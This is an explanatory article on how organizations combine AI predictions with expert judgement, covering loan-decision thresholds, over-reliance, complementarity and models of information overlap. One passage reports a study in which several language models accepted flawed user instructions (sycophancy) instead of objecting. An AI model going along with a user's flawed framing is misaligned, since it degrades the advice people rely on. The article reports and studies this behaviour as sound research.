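# How Organizations Combine AI Predictions with Expert Judgement to Make Decisions

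## Automated decisions and decisions people make with AI predictions

Many organizations use artificial intelligence (AI) to estimate facts they cannot yet observe, such as whether a borrower will repay, whether a mass in the liver is malignant, or whether a card payment is fraudulent. In automated decision-making, a system acts on the estimate without a person judging the case. In collaborative decision-making, a person, usually trained in the field, interprets the estimate, weighs it with other information and makes the final decision. Both can use the same software, and they can be hard for outsiders to tell apart.

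A bank can automate its loan decisions or have a loan officer make them with the help of an AI prediction. In both cases, a scoring model calculates a score from the applicant's form and credit record. In an automated process, software compares the score with a cut-off and sends an approval or rejection without anyone at the bank opening the file. In a collaborative process, a loan officer reads the score and checks the file, which might show that the applicant started a better-paid job last month, before making a decision.

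American banks automate some loan decisions and have staff make others. *Lending and Loan Portfolio Risk Management*, a 2026 booklet for bank examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, describes software that sorts applications into four groups: auto-approve, auto-decline, recommended approve and recommended decline. The two "recommended" groups generally go to a member of staff. Most unsecured loans fall into the automatic groups, while secured loans usually get some manual review, including of the collateral's value.

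### From a prediction to a decision

Automated decisions and decisions people make with AI predictions both start from the same prediction, which is an estimate of an unknown fact about the case, often a probability. In *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) describe a decision as a choice of action whose payoff depends on an uncertain state of the world. Prediction narrows down the state, while judgment is the separate work of finding out the payoff of each action in each state. In one of their examples, a machine reports that a mass in a patient's liver has a 66.6% chance of being benign, a 33.3% chance of being malignant and a 0.1% chance of not being real. To decide whether to do a biopsy, someone must still work out what the biopsy would mean for the patient in each of the three states, and what doing nothing would mean. Agrawal and colleagues assumed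 that only people could make these judgments, but prediction and judgment would remain separate even if machines could make them too, because a probability does not include the payoffs.

For a yes-or-no prediction, the payoffs reduce to the costs of two kinds of error. In lending, if default is the "positive" outcome, a false positive is a predicted default by someone who would have repaid, and a false negative is a predicted repayment by someone who defaults. According to *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (2025), a false negative costs the bank an amount proportional to the customer's debt, and a false positive costs it the profit it would have made from the customer it turned away.

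These costs determine the threshold, the probability at which the decision should change. Let *p* be the probability of default, *D* the loss if the borrower defaults and *G* the profit if the borrower repays. Approving the loan has an expected cost of *p* × *D*, and rejecting it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *G*. Rejecting is cheaper when *p* is above *G* / (*G* + *D*). *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) applies the same formula to credit approval and calculates a separate threshold for each customer, because the possible losses and profits differ so much between customers.

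Suppose the bank gains $1,000 if the borrower repays the loan and loses $9,000 if the borrower defaults. The threshold is then a 10% chance of default, so the bank rejects an applicant with a 15% chance. If collateral would cut the loss to $4,000, the threshold rises to 20% and the same applicant gets the loan.

The formula also works in reverse, so any threshold implies a judgement about how bad each error is relative to the other. According to *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025), a threshold of 10% treats correctly classifying a positive case as nine times as important as correctly classifying a negative one. Many classifiers use 50%, which treats both errors as equally bad. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) describes this threshold as a convention without a clear principle behind it. It also cites a US National Comprehensive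 Cancer Network guideline that recommends annual surveillance below a predicted probability of 1.7% and some form of preventive treatment above it. By the formula, that threshold treats a missed case as about 58 times as bad as a needless treatment.

This arithmetic depends on the predictions being calibrated, which means, for instance, that about 70% of the cases with a predicted probability of 70% turn out positive. *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) manual for bank examiners with text that dates from 2007, gives an example in which the odds chart for a score implies that 1 borrower in 20 will go bad, but 5 in 20 do at the bank using it. Such a score may still rank borrowers in the right order. A model that gave every applicant the bank's average default rate would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help the bank choose among them,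 so calibration alone is not enough.

### Four arrangements

An organization with both experts and a predictive system can arrange them in four ways:

- A person decides alone, as a loan officer does with no score on the screen.
- The AI decides alone, as when software declines an application overnight.
- The AI supplies a prediction and a person makes the final decision.
- The organization divides the cases, leaving some to the AI and sending the rest to people. This is selective automation.

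Which arrangement fits depends largely on the task, and in practice organizations use one arrangement inside another. The OCC's four groups divide the cases, for example, and decisions within the two "recommended" groups are collaborative. Some banks use a cut-off band instead of a single cut-off score, and according to the FDIC, cases with scores in the band get additional human review. Machine learning can also divide the cases. *DeCoDe* (He, Zou and Shi, 2025) presents a system in which a network assigns each case to the AI, a person, or both together.

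The phrase "human in the loop" covers several of these arrangements without distinguishing them. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) propose asking what happens if the person does nothing. If no decision is made, the person is a gate, like a loan officer who must sign every loan. If the decision takes effect anyway, but the person could have stopped or changed it, the person is a switch. A supervisor who monitors automatic loan approvals is a switch, and those approvals remain automated decisions.

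However, knowing that a person is a gate tells us very little about who is deciding. Baum and Laux count a mandatory sign-off as a gate "however routine", but add that the person also needs the capacity, information and authority to make the position meaningful. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) define "full automation" as the rule under which the final decision always equals the AI's. An officer who signs whatever the software recommends is following that rule. The bank pays the officer's salary but gets the same decisions, including the errors, as it would from the AI alone. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) use the title word for the practice of advertising a human in the loop who has no evident effect on decisions.

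A record of constant agreement does not prove that this is happening. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) says only that persistent agreement, even after warnings that a prediction is uncertain, is "consistent with rubber-stamping". A careful officer working with a very good model would also agree nearly every time. The two officers come apart only on the cases where the model is wrong, which is where an organization has to look. (The law has its own tests of real human involvement.)

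### The steps of a collaborative decision

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a decision that a person makes using an AI's prediction. The person doesn't know the state *Y*, such as whether a loan applicant will default, but has their own information *H* and the AI's signal *A*. They apply a decision rule δ(*H*, *A*), which need not be a good one. The quality of the arrangement is the expected loss when the rule's decisions are compared with the actual state. The model covers a single moment, but in a working loan office other steps come before and after it, and each can fail in its own way.

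An error in the credit record produces an error in the score, and missing information can too. According to the FDIC, if a lender fails to report a customer's credit limit, the model may substitute the highest balance the customer ever had, which makes the customer look closer to the limit than they are and lowers the score.

A model's output can be wrong even when the input is right. A model becomes less accurate as the economy and the customers change, and one trained only on data from years of growth may do badly in a recession. A model can also fail when a bank applies it to a group of borrowers it wasn't designed for.

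Experts seldom see a model's whole output. When a loan officer's screen shows "recommended decline", it combines the prediction with a threshold that someone chose based on their view of the costs. The officer can't tell whether the applicant's predicted risk of default is 11% or 60%, so an officer who knows that the loan has unusually good collateral can't weigh that against the risk.

The officer also brings information to the decision. Some of it is contextual information, meaning facts about the case that the expert has and the AI does not, such as the new job. The model has already used the rest. Amin and colleagues call this redundant part information overlap, meaning the share of the AI's information that the expert already has. An officer who marks the applicant down for a missed payment in the file, when the score already reflects it, counts the same evidence twice. The officer can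 also wrongly assume that the score covers everything and fail to consider the new job.

The officer then has to combine all this and either follow the recommendation or override it. The OCC's *Retail Lending* booklet defines the two kinds of override that credit departments distinguish. A low-side override approves an applicant who scored below the minimum. A high-side override declines an applicant who scored above it, typically for a reason such as insufficient income or a recent bankruptcy. Both kinds can rest on real knowledge or be mistakes.

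A bank may wait two years to learn whether approving an applicant was sound, because FICO scores, the best-known credit scores in the United States, rank people by their likelihood of serious delinquency over the following 24 months. The bank never learns how rejected applicants would have behaved, so model builders make assumptions about them, a practice called reject inference.

That gap also affects the last step, feedback, when outcomes are reported to the people who maintain the model and, in some organizations, to the officers. An officer who turns down good applicants doesn't find out that they would have repaid. Once officers have overridden some of the model's decisions, the bank's loans reflect both the model's judgement and the officers', and the FDIC warns that this can seriously compromise later checks of the model.

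### Following the AI too much or too little

People over-rely on AI when they follow a wrong prediction although their own judgement would have been right. For example, a loan officer over-relies by rejecting a sound applicant they were about to approve because the AI wrongly gives the applicant a bad score. People under-rely on AI when they reject a correct prediction and their own judgement is wrong, as when an officer dismisses an accurate warning and lends to someone who defaults. Automation bias is the tendency to over-rely on AI. Algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use a machine's advice, is one cause of under-reliance.

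With two possible answers, a person and an AI that disagree cannot both be right, and the person can either keep their first judgement or switch. That leaves the four outcomes that *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) lists. For an applicant who would in fact repay, they look like this:

| Officer's first judgement | AI's recommendation | Final decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | Decline | Approve | Correct self-reliance |
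| Approve | Decline | Decline | Over-reliance |
| Decline | Approve | Approve | Correct reliance on the AI |
| Decline | Approve | Decline | Under-reliance |

The table omits cases where the officer and the AI agreed from the start, because they don't show whether the officer followed the AI or reached the same view independently. The table also requires a record of the officer's first judgement, which many workplaces do not keep. The literature uses the term "over-reliance" more loosely. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) defines it as accepting incorrect advice, whatever the person would have decided alone. The paper also distinguishes reliance, which is behaviour, from trust, which is an attitude. For example, an officer may distrust a score but follow it anyway because the queue is long.

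Accepting the AI's wrong recommendations and rejecting its correct ones are errors that should be measured together. An officer who rejects every recommendation will catch all of the AI's mistakes, but will also reject everything it got right. For this reason, *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recommends that any test of whether people catch AI errors also measure whether they leave correct output alone.

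### Better than the person, or better than both

Augmentation and complementarity are two standards for judging the result. Augmentation means that the person with AI does better than the person alone. Complementarity, which some authors call synergy, means that the person with AI does better than either the person or the AI alone. Campagner and colleagues write *X* for the truth and *H*, *A* and *F* for the person's judgement, the AI's judgement and the final decision. Augmentation of the person is then Pr(*F* = *X*) > Pr(*H* = *X*), and synergy also requires Pr(*F* = *X*) > Pr(*A* = *X*).

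Suppose that out of 100 loan applications, an officer alone would decide 80 correctly and the model alone 85. If the officer gets 83 right with the model's help, that is augmentation, but the bank would have made fewer errors by using the model alone. If the officer gets 88 right, it is complementarity. If the officer gets only 77 right, the model has made the officer's decisions worse, which Amin and colleagues call impairment. These counts weight all errors equally. When a default costs nine times as much as a lost customer, 83 correct decisions with few defaults among the errors can be worth more than 85 with many, so the comparison should use expected costs.

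### The tool, the people, the work and the organization

Whether an arrangement reaches either standard depends on more than the model's accuracy, and researchers call the view that includes these other factors "socio-technical". *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) describes socio-technical design as fitting together human needs and capabilities, organizational structures and technical artefacts. *Human-AI Interaction in Decision-Making* (Zhe and Vartiainen, 2025) divides the factors more finely, into people, goals, technology, processes, infrastructure and culture.

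Four headings are enough to describe the loan office. The tool is the model and its screen, including whether the officer sees a probability or a recommendation. The people are the officers, with their training and experience of past scores. The work is the flow of files, including how many arrive in a day and whether officers have time to phone an employer. The organization decides who may override the model, who answers for a bad loan and what earns a bonus. Bonuses can undermine all the other arrangements. The OCC warns that loan officers whose pay depends on volume may compromise the quality of loans to meet their targets.

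Written rules only partly describe this system. Herrmann observes that management's regulations take effect only to the extent that they become part of everyday practice. For example, a bank may require its officers to read the file before they open the score, but they may well open the score first on a day with forty applications waiting.

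## Which decisions suit people and AI working together

The usual advice is to automate structured tasks and keep people involved in complex, less structured ones. This idea dates back at least to 1960, when Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, described a continuum from programmed to non-programmed decisions in *The New Science of Management Decision*. Programmed decisions are routine and have a definite procedure. Non-programmed decisions are novel, unstructured and consequential, so people must rely on general intelligence to make them.

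*A Framework for Management Information Systems* (Gorry and Morton, 1971) renamed the two ends "structured" and "unstructured" and applied them to the stages of a decision. Simon had described three stages: noticing a problem, working out possible actions, and choosing one. Reordering a part with steady demand is structured at every stage, because stock falling below a set level signals the problem, a formula gives the quantity, and the computer places the order. A decision is semi-structured if one or two stages lack a set procedure, and Gorry and Morton expected interactive computer systems to help most with these decisions.

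Important decisions can be structured. Gorry and Morton classed an oil company's choice between large tankers, small tankers and pipelines as structured, because the economics largely determine the answer. They classed the daily scheduling of jobs on workshop machines as unstructured, because nobody had a good model for it.

Structure therefore depends partly on the tools available. *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (Simon, 1973) lists six marks of a well-structured problem, including a definite test for any proposed solution and an accurate account of what each action will do in the world. Few real problems have all six. In Simon's view, problems become well structured "only in the process of being prepared for the problem solvers". An architect designing an original house has an ill-structured problem, but one who uses a standard design does not. Banks did something similar when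 they replaced "Should we lend to this person?" with "Will this person fall seriously behind within 24 months?" The new question has a definite answer, but it leaves out part of the old one.

### Five factors and three structures

Shrestha, Ben-Menahem and von Krogh (2019), in *Organizational Decision-Making Structures in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, compared human and AI decisions on five factors:

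- how specific the search space is, meaning how precisely the organization can define the question and the possible answers
- whether people can interpret the process and its outcome
- how many alternatives there are
- how fast the decision must be
- whether the same inputs would produce the same decision again

Nearly all of these factors favour automating checks for card fraud. The question is narrow, the bank has only a moment to check each of millions of payments, and it wants to treat identical payments the same way. When the bank chooses a new head of lending, by contrast, it has a handful of candidates and weeks to decide. The directors disagree about what the job requires, and they will have to explain their choice.

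Shrestha and colleagues then described three structures. Under full delegation, the AI decides alone, as in the fraud check. In a sequential structure, the AI's output becomes a person's input, or the reverse. For example, software might cut 2,000 job applications to 20 for a manager to interview, or a fashion buyer might pick 50 coats and leave software to set the order quantities. In an aggregated structure, people and AI judge the same case separately and a rule combines their answers, as when a four-member credit committee gives a model a fifth vote.

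In the hiring example, the manager never sees the 1,980 applicants whom the software turned down, so those rejections are automated decisions rather than joint ones.

The five factors also leave out how serious a mistake would be. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Designing AI Systems With Human-Machine Teams* sorts decisions by risk and by openness, meaning how far the relevant variables are unknown in advance. Warehouse vehicles follow clear rules at low risk, so they can run with a supervisor. Delivery drones also follow rules, but flying over a dense city is riskier, so someone must be ready to step in. Choosing social media influencers for a brand is open but low-risk, and people mainly train the system. Reading medical scans is open and high-risk, so experts keep the final authority. The scheme draws on more than 20 case studies, which can show that companies use these arrangements but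 not that each one works better than the others in its own setting.

"Complex" and "less structured" also mean different things. Jarrahi (2018), in *Artificial intelligence and the future of work*, saw AI as strongest at handling complexity and people as strongest at handling uncertainty and equivocality. A complex decision has more relevant variables than a person can keep in mind, an uncertain one lacks information, and an equivocal one allows conflicting interpretations. On this view, a decision with 400 variables, good records and a clear outcome suits a model very well, and its complexity isn't a reason to involve a person.

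All these schemes classify a task as it is at one moment. Raisch and Krakowski (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence and Management*, argued that organizations cannot keep automation and augmentation apart for long, because people discover rules good enough to automate a task by working on it with a machine. They use "augmentation" for any close collaboration between people and machines, whether or not it improves on the person alone. At JP Morgan Chase, experienced recruiters spent a year working with an AI system to find reliable predictors of job performance and remove biased ones. The bank then automated the assessment of candidates. If the jobs change, the criteria will go out of date and the bank will need the recruiters again.

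### What makes a decision less structured

"Less structured" covers at least five properties, and a person contributes something different in each case.

Some decisions depend on facts missing from the AI's data, such as a loan applicant's new job. A person adds these facts, and the bank can check later whether doing so made its decisions more accurate.

A decision may also serve several aims at once. A bank wants to make a profit, keep long-standing customers and treat similar loan applicants alike, and someone has to decide how much of one aim to give up for another. But they don't have to decide this again for each application, and loan officers who weigh the aims differently will treat similar applicants differently.

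A model has few examples of rare cases to learn from. A person can sometimes reason from causes instead, for instance about a borrower whose trade barely existed two years ago. But the person has also seen few such cases, so their only advantage may be that they notice the case is unusual and ask for more information before deciding.

Some decisions have no agreed right answer. Two capable directors may rank candidates for head of lending differently, and no later event will show which director was right. A person with the authority to make such a decision can choose and defend the choice, but can't make it more accurate.

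Finally, the decision may change the outcome being predicted. If a bank charges a risky borrower a higher interest rate, the higher payments make default more likely. If a shop cuts its prices, its rivals may follow. A model trained on past records has learned what happened under past policies, but a manager can think through how others will react to a new policy and try it in one branch first.

### The case for the formula

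The strongest evidence against leaving less structured decisions to people comes from psychology. *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (Meehl, 1954) reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts' predictions with those of simple statistical formulas, on matters such as whether a prisoner would break parole. The formulas did at least as well in nearly all of them. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) pooled 136 studies and found formulas about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and experts in 6% to 16%. Experts did relatively worse when the evidence included an interview, which counts against the view that they add value by meeting the applicant.

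Few people would have called these tasks structured before someone wrote a formula for them. A formula has the advantage of applying the same weights every time, while an expert may weigh the same fact differently from one day to the next. However, the studies needed known outcomes to score the predictions, so they don't cover decisions with no agreed right answer. They also mostly compared experts with formulas, whereas in a collaborative decision the expert sees the formula's output.

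Meehl also supplied the best-known reply. If a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but you know that the professor has just broken a leg, you would be right to ignore the formula. The broken leg is a rare, decisive fact that the formula doesn't include, and no one can list all such facts in advance. But Meehl doubted that experts could tell these facts from the many that merely feel decisive.

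Suppose a yes-or-no model is right 85% of the time and both kinds of error are equally harmful. Overriding it because of a particular fact is worthwhile only if that fact raises the chance that the model is wrong from 15% to above 50%. To do that, the fact must be more than 85/15, or about 5.7, times as common among the model's errors as among its correct predictions. For a model that is right 95% of the time, it must be more than 19 times as common. A broken leg easily meets this threshold, but an applicant's nervous manner probably does not.

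In a 2009 analysis of forecasts from four supply-chain companies, Fildes and colleagues found that small human adjustments tended to make the forecasts less accurate, while large ones tended to improve them (cited in Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026, *AI Agents for Inventory Control*). People may make large adjustments mainly when they know something specific.

### An inventory game with three kinds of collaboration

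Baek and colleagues also ran an experiment on stock reordering, Gorry and Morton's example of a structured decision. They made it less structured by using real sales data, in which demand shifts with seasons and fashions. In one game, some orders never arrived, but the system still counted them as on their way.

The 69 participants played in a classroom, choosing how much of a product to order in each period. Unsold stock cost money and unmet demand meant lost sales. Each participant was due to play three games, one in each of three modes, in a random arrangement. In one mode, participants saw a standard formula's recommendation before deciding how much to order. In another, they also saw a language model's recommendation and explanation. In the third, the language model placed the orders and participants could give it written guidance every four periods. The researchers also ran the formula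 and the language model without people. A score of 1 would mean meeting all demand with no stock left over.

| Who advises | Who decides | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Formula | 0.376 |
| Formula | Person | 0.466 |
| Formula | Language model | 0.482 |
| Formula, plus a person's occasional guidance | Language model | 0.464 |
| Formula and language model | Person | 0.534 |

People did best when they had both recommendations and made the decision themselves. After adjusting for the player and the game, they scored about 0.07 higher than in either of the other two human modes, a difference far larger than chance would explain. Occasional guidance did not raise the language model's score.

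The best mode scored about 10% higher than the better of the person and the AI. That meets the definition of complementarity, though the "person alone" already had the formula's advice, and the experiment had no group of unaided people. The result still stands out because a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI together often fail to beat the better of the two.

A group's average score can show complementarity even when no individual's score does. If weak players copy the AI and strong players ignore it, each person only matches the better of their own score and the AI's, but the group's average can still beat both the AI and the average person working alone. Baek and colleagues therefore defined an individual effect, which is a person's score with the AI minus the higher of their score without it and the AI's own score. This effect averaged 0.048 in one game,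 −0.012 in another and 0.022 in the last. Only the 0.048 was clearly different from zero.

Nobody played the same game both with and without the language model, so the researchers could not calculate the effect for any one person, but they could estimate the minimum share of people who gained. For example, if 70% of players with the AI score above some level, but only 40% would have reached it by taking the better of their own result and the AI's, then at least 30% must have gained. The estimated minimums were 60%, 30% and 36%.

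The two lower figures are weak evidence because each came from only about 20 players per mode and the method picks the largest gap between two groups. With so few players, it could easily produce a gap of 10 or 20 points even if nobody had gained. In the game with the negative average, some people must have done worse than they or the AI would have done alone, even if others gained.

The players' changes to the AI's orders suggest where the gains came from. Players reacted to sudden jumps in demand, and they ordered fewer blazers in summer and more towards autumn. When shipments went missing, the language model sometimes followed the formula, which still counted the lost stock, while players ordered more. Much like a broken leg, a lost shipment is a specific fact that makes the formula's answer wrong.

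### Managerial decisions with unclear instructions

In the inventory game, performance is measured by profit. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu, 2026) examines decisions without such a measure. Its 30 scenarios are divided equally between strategic, tactical and operational decisions, and each contains three kinds of ambiguity. In one, users are becoming emotionally attached to a company's AI companion. Its constitution forbids features that create dependency, an investor demands maximum daily use, and the product must achieve "broad market adoption", which nobody defines.

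Four language models first had to identify the ambiguities. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 95.6% correct, and DeepSeek 3.2 did worst, with 83.3%. But guessing would have scored 75% on average, because the models were told that each scenario contained exactly three of four listed types.

Three management academics then answered the clarifying questions Gemini had written. In the AI companion scenario, they decided that users' long-term health came before the investor's demand. Gemini recommended a decision for each scenario with all the ambiguities left in, with one and with none. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, graded these recommendations from 1 to 5. The average grade for keeping to the constraints rose from 3.15 to 4.53 as the ambiguities were removed, and the grades for the soundness of the decision and the quality of the justification also rose.

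Some of this improvement follows from the study's design, since a model can follow a constraint more easily once someone has stated it. In the companion scenario, Gemini recommended limits and warnings for users both before and after the clarification, and the experts' answers changed only its reasons. The study also didn't test managers deciding alone, so it cannot show whether the combination did better than they would have.

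Clarification made no difference to how practical the plans seemed. A manager could not have told from how confident and workable a plan sounded whether it was based on the company's priorities or on the model's guesses.

Operational decisions, the most structured type, scored highest for practicality, but strategic decisions scored higher than operational ones for keeping to constraints and for soundness. This was unexpected because strategic decisions should have scored worse on all three measures if less structured decisions were simply harder for AI.

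The grades are uncertain. When 16 practising managers rated ten of the answers, the average correlation between two managers' ratings was only 0.16, partly because most scores were near the top of the scale. The AI grader's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with the managers' average, but were about a point lower.

Ozturk Birim and colleagues ran a smaller test of what happens when the person is wrong. They put a flawed instruction into each of three scenarios to test for sycophancy, the tendency of language models to go along with what the user says. One instruction counted 100 users in the first month as broad adoption of a product meant to solve a global problem. Claude objected, but the other three models accepted it. Another required half the customers for a bottled product to switch to tubes while bottle sales stayed the same. Gemini and Claude objected, GPT-5.1 noticed the problem but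 tried to comply, and DeepSeek went along. With one scenario per flaw, the test is too small to rank the models, but it does show that a person who frames the problem badly can make the AI's advice worse.

### How far the boundary has moved

Gorry and Morton expected the line between structured and unstructured decisions to keep moving. Well-paid middle managers had reordered stock until a formula did better on standard items. They expected managers to still have plenty of work, because there would be ten more problems for every one solved.

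Language models have again changed which decisions suit AI, because they can use information that a formula cannot. Baek and colleagues tested this with no people involved, on 1,320 inventory games in which the language model could read product descriptions and, in the games based on real sales, calendar dates. When delivery times were random and some orders never arrived, the formula scored 0.154 and the language model 0.353. When demand was steady and deliveries were reliable, the formula scored 0.802 and the language model 0.653, because the language model sometimes treated random variation as a trend. Across all the games, a language model given the formula's recommendations scored 0.538, higher than either alone.

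Language models can use written notes, which reduces the advantage people have from knowing facts that are missing from the data. Once a loan officer has typed a note about an applicant's new job, a language model can take it into account. The officer's remaining advantage is knowing, or being able to find out, facts that nobody has recorded.

It also weakens Jarrahi's division of labour. In the inventory game, the language model improved on the formula by noticing shifts in demand, seasons and lost orders, and people improved on the language model through the same kind of reasoning. Baek and colleagues concluded that people and language models reason alike but make partly different mistakes, so each can catch some of the other's. If so, people will have less to add as the models make fewer mistakes. The researchers accept that stronger models could narrow or reverse the advantage of letting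 the person decide, and models stronger than those in either study are already in use.

Weighing several aims has changed less. In the inventory games without people, the researchers varied how costly it was to run out of stock compared with holding too much. As running out became more costly, the share of periods with stock left over rose from 47% to 60% with the formula, but only from 74% to 76% with the language model alone. Better models may well learn to follow stated costs more closely, but someone still has to state them. In the AI companion scenario, that means deciding whether the company's constitution outranks its investor, which is a question about who has authority in the company.

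## When a person and an AI together can beat either alone

Suppose again that out of 100 loan applications, an officer alone would decide 80 correctly and the model alone 85. Whether the officer can get more than 85 right with the model's help depends mostly on the cases where the two disagree, because when both give the same answer, the officer has little reason to change it.

The number of disagreements depends on how often the officer and the model make the same mistakes. If their errors are independent, the model is right in 85% of the cases the officer gets right and 85% of those the officer gets wrong. Both are then right in 68 of the 80 cases the officer gets right, only the model is right in 17 cases, only the officer is right in 12, and both are wrong in 3. They disagree in the 29 cases where only one of them is right. An officer who always sided with the model would get 17 of these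 right and match its total of 85, so the officer must get more than 17 right to beat it.

If the officer and the model are both wrong in 12 cases, they disagree in only 11, and the model is right in 8 of those. To beat the model alone, the officer must settle more than 8 of the 11 correctly. Even if the officer settled all 11 correctly, they would get only 88 cases right, compared with 97 when the errors are independent.

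A better model is also harder for the officer to improve on. If the model gets 95 right and the errors are independent, the two disagree in 23 cases. The model is right in 19 of these and the officer in 4, so the officer must settle more than 19 correctly to beat the model alone.

| | Only the AI is right | Only the officer is right | Both are wrong | Disagreements the officer must settle correctly | Best possible total |
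|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI gets 85, independent errors | 17 | 12 | 3 | More than 17 of 29 | 97 |
| AI gets 85, 12 shared errors | 8 | 3 | 12 | More than 8 of 11 | 88 |
| AI gets 95, independent errors | 19 | 4 | 1 | More than 19 of 23 | 99 |

### The exact condition

The officer makes more correct decisions than the model alone would if more than half of the officer's overrides are right, because each right override adds one correct decision to the total and each wrong override removes one.

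Campagner and colleagues proved this for yes-or-no decisions in general and called the condition human correction. The matching condition, algorithmic correction, is that when people switch from their own answer to the AI's, the AI is right more than half of the time. If people never change an answer that they and the AI agree on, complementarity occurs exactly when both conditions hold. If the AI alone is more accurate than people alone, human correction is enough, because people with the AI who beat the AI alone also beat people alone.

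People sometimes change an answer that they and the AI agreed on, perhaps because the AI's output made them look at the case again. To beat the AI, they must then correct more of its wrong answers than they spoil of its right ones, counting both these changes and the cases where they disagreed with the AI and overrode it.

None of these conditions involves the officer's overall accuracy. Campagner and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Peng and colleagues that a rule based only on the overall accuracy of the person and the AI generally cannot beat both. If the officer knows only that the model is right 85% of the time and the officer 80%, the best option is to follow the model every time. To do better, the officer needs some sign of which cases the model has got wrong.

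### How much the AI adds to what the expert knows

The 100-case example assumes a pattern of errors. Amin and colleagues trace that pattern to the information that the person and the AI each have.

They define the value of a signal, *v*(*S*), as the amount by which it would reduce the expected loss if someone used it perfectly. The value of the AI to an expert is its marginal value, which is the value of both signals together minus the value of the expert's own information:

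*v*(*A*|*H*) = *v*(*A*, *H*) − *v*(*H*)

An accurate AI can add almost nothing to an expert's judgement. If it detects the same signs in an X-ray as a radiologist does, it could help a novice a great deal but the radiologist hardly at all.

An AI's prediction can be much more useful when combined with an expert's judgement than when used alone. Suppose that 1 patient in 1,000 has a disease, and that a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of the patients who have it and wrongly flag 1% of those who don't. If they rely on independent evidence, a flag from either one raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%, which may be too low to justify treatment. Flags from both raise it to 83%, which may be high enough.

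People rarely use a signal perfectly, so Amin and colleagues subtract a penalty for imperfect use. For squared error and similar measures of loss, they proved that

improvement over the person alone = *v*(*A*|*H*) − penalty for imperfect use

If the penalty is larger than the marginal value, the person does worse with the AI than without it.

### Three levels of information overlap

To find out when a person and an AI together can beat either alone, Amin and colleagues model knowledge as a large pool of separate clues. The expert and the AI each have some of the clues, and the information overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the expert also has. The expert in the model makes one mistake. They treat the AI's answer as independent evidence and so count the shared clues twice.

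The person is estimating a number, and the loss is the squared error. The model measures the strength of information by its precision, which is one divided by the variance of its errors. Let τ₀ be the precision of general background knowledge, τ_H that of the expert's information and τ_A that of the AI's, and let *T* be the sum of all three. The expected losses are:

- person alone: 1 / (τ₀ + τ_H)
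- AI alone: 1 / (τ₀ + τ_A)
- person with the AI: 1 / *T* + 2λτ_A / *T*²

The last term in the third formula is the cost of overlap. It reflects both the lack of new information and the double counting.

Suppose that the expert already has two-thirds of the AI's clues and that τ₀ and τ_H are both 1. The formulas then give these losses for a weak, a medium and a strong AI (lower is better):

| AI's precision | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI | Person using the AI perfectly |
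|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.500 | 0.714 | 0.509 | 0.487 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.481 | 0.455 |
| 1.4 | 0.500 | 0.417 | 0.456 | 0.415 |

The weak AI makes the person perform worse (impairment). With the medium AI, the two together do better than either alone (complementarity). The strong AI still helps the person (augmentation), but it does better alone than the person does with it. Amin and colleagues call this last regime automation, because the organization would get the best results by letting the AI decide.

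The order of these regimes depends on the overlap:

- **Low overlap (below one-half).** Even a weak AI helps, because most of its information is new to the expert. As the AI improves, complementarity gives way to automation.
- **Middle overlap.** A weak AI impairs the person, a better one produces complementarity, and a still better one makes automation best.
- **High overlap.** Complementarity never occurs. The person should decide alone until the AI's information is more precise than theirs, and after that the AI should decide alone.

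High overlap begins at ½ + τ_H / (2(τ₀ + τ_H)), which is 75% in the example above. The boundary is higher for experts whose own information is more precise.

Automation eventually does better than the person with the AI because the person's mistake adds more to the loss as the AI improves. In the table, the gap between the person with the AI and the perfect user grows from 0.022 to 0.041. A stronger AI's prediction already reflects much of what the expert knows, so the expert's own view should get less weight, but a person who treats the prediction and their own view as independent gives their view too much. A perfect user always does at least slightly better than the AI alone, but in the bottom row the reduction in loss is only 0.002, and an organization might reasonably decide that this isn't worth an expert's time.

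### What the model assumes

Amin and colleagues describe automation as inevitable if AI keeps improving and people's use of it does not. They assume that errors follow a normal distribution, that all clues are equally informative, and that the person knows exactly how reliable both they and the AI are. Real experts often misjudge both, and they may also ignore good advice, which would change the thresholds.

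Amin and colleagues also assume that overlap stays the same as the AI improves, because they suppose that a better AI draws more clues from the same pool and so picks up new and familiar ones in the same proportion as before. Giving the AI a new source, such as officers' typed notes, would change the pool. If the notes contain facts the officer already knows, overlap would rise.

Complementarity can also last if an AI has access to only a small part of the relevant information, because it will run out of clues before it reaches the automation threshold. This may be the case where an expert examines patients or visits borrowers.

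No one has yet used the model to predict results in a real workplace. Amin and colleagues leave measuring overlap in fields such as medical diagnosis to future work.

### When nobody knows how good the AI is

People often have to use an AI before they know how accurate it is for their task. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) gives the example of a scientist who can easily ask a language model to forecast the results of many experiments but can run only a few of them. The scientist can see how often the model's forecasts match their own, but not how often the model's forecasts are correct.

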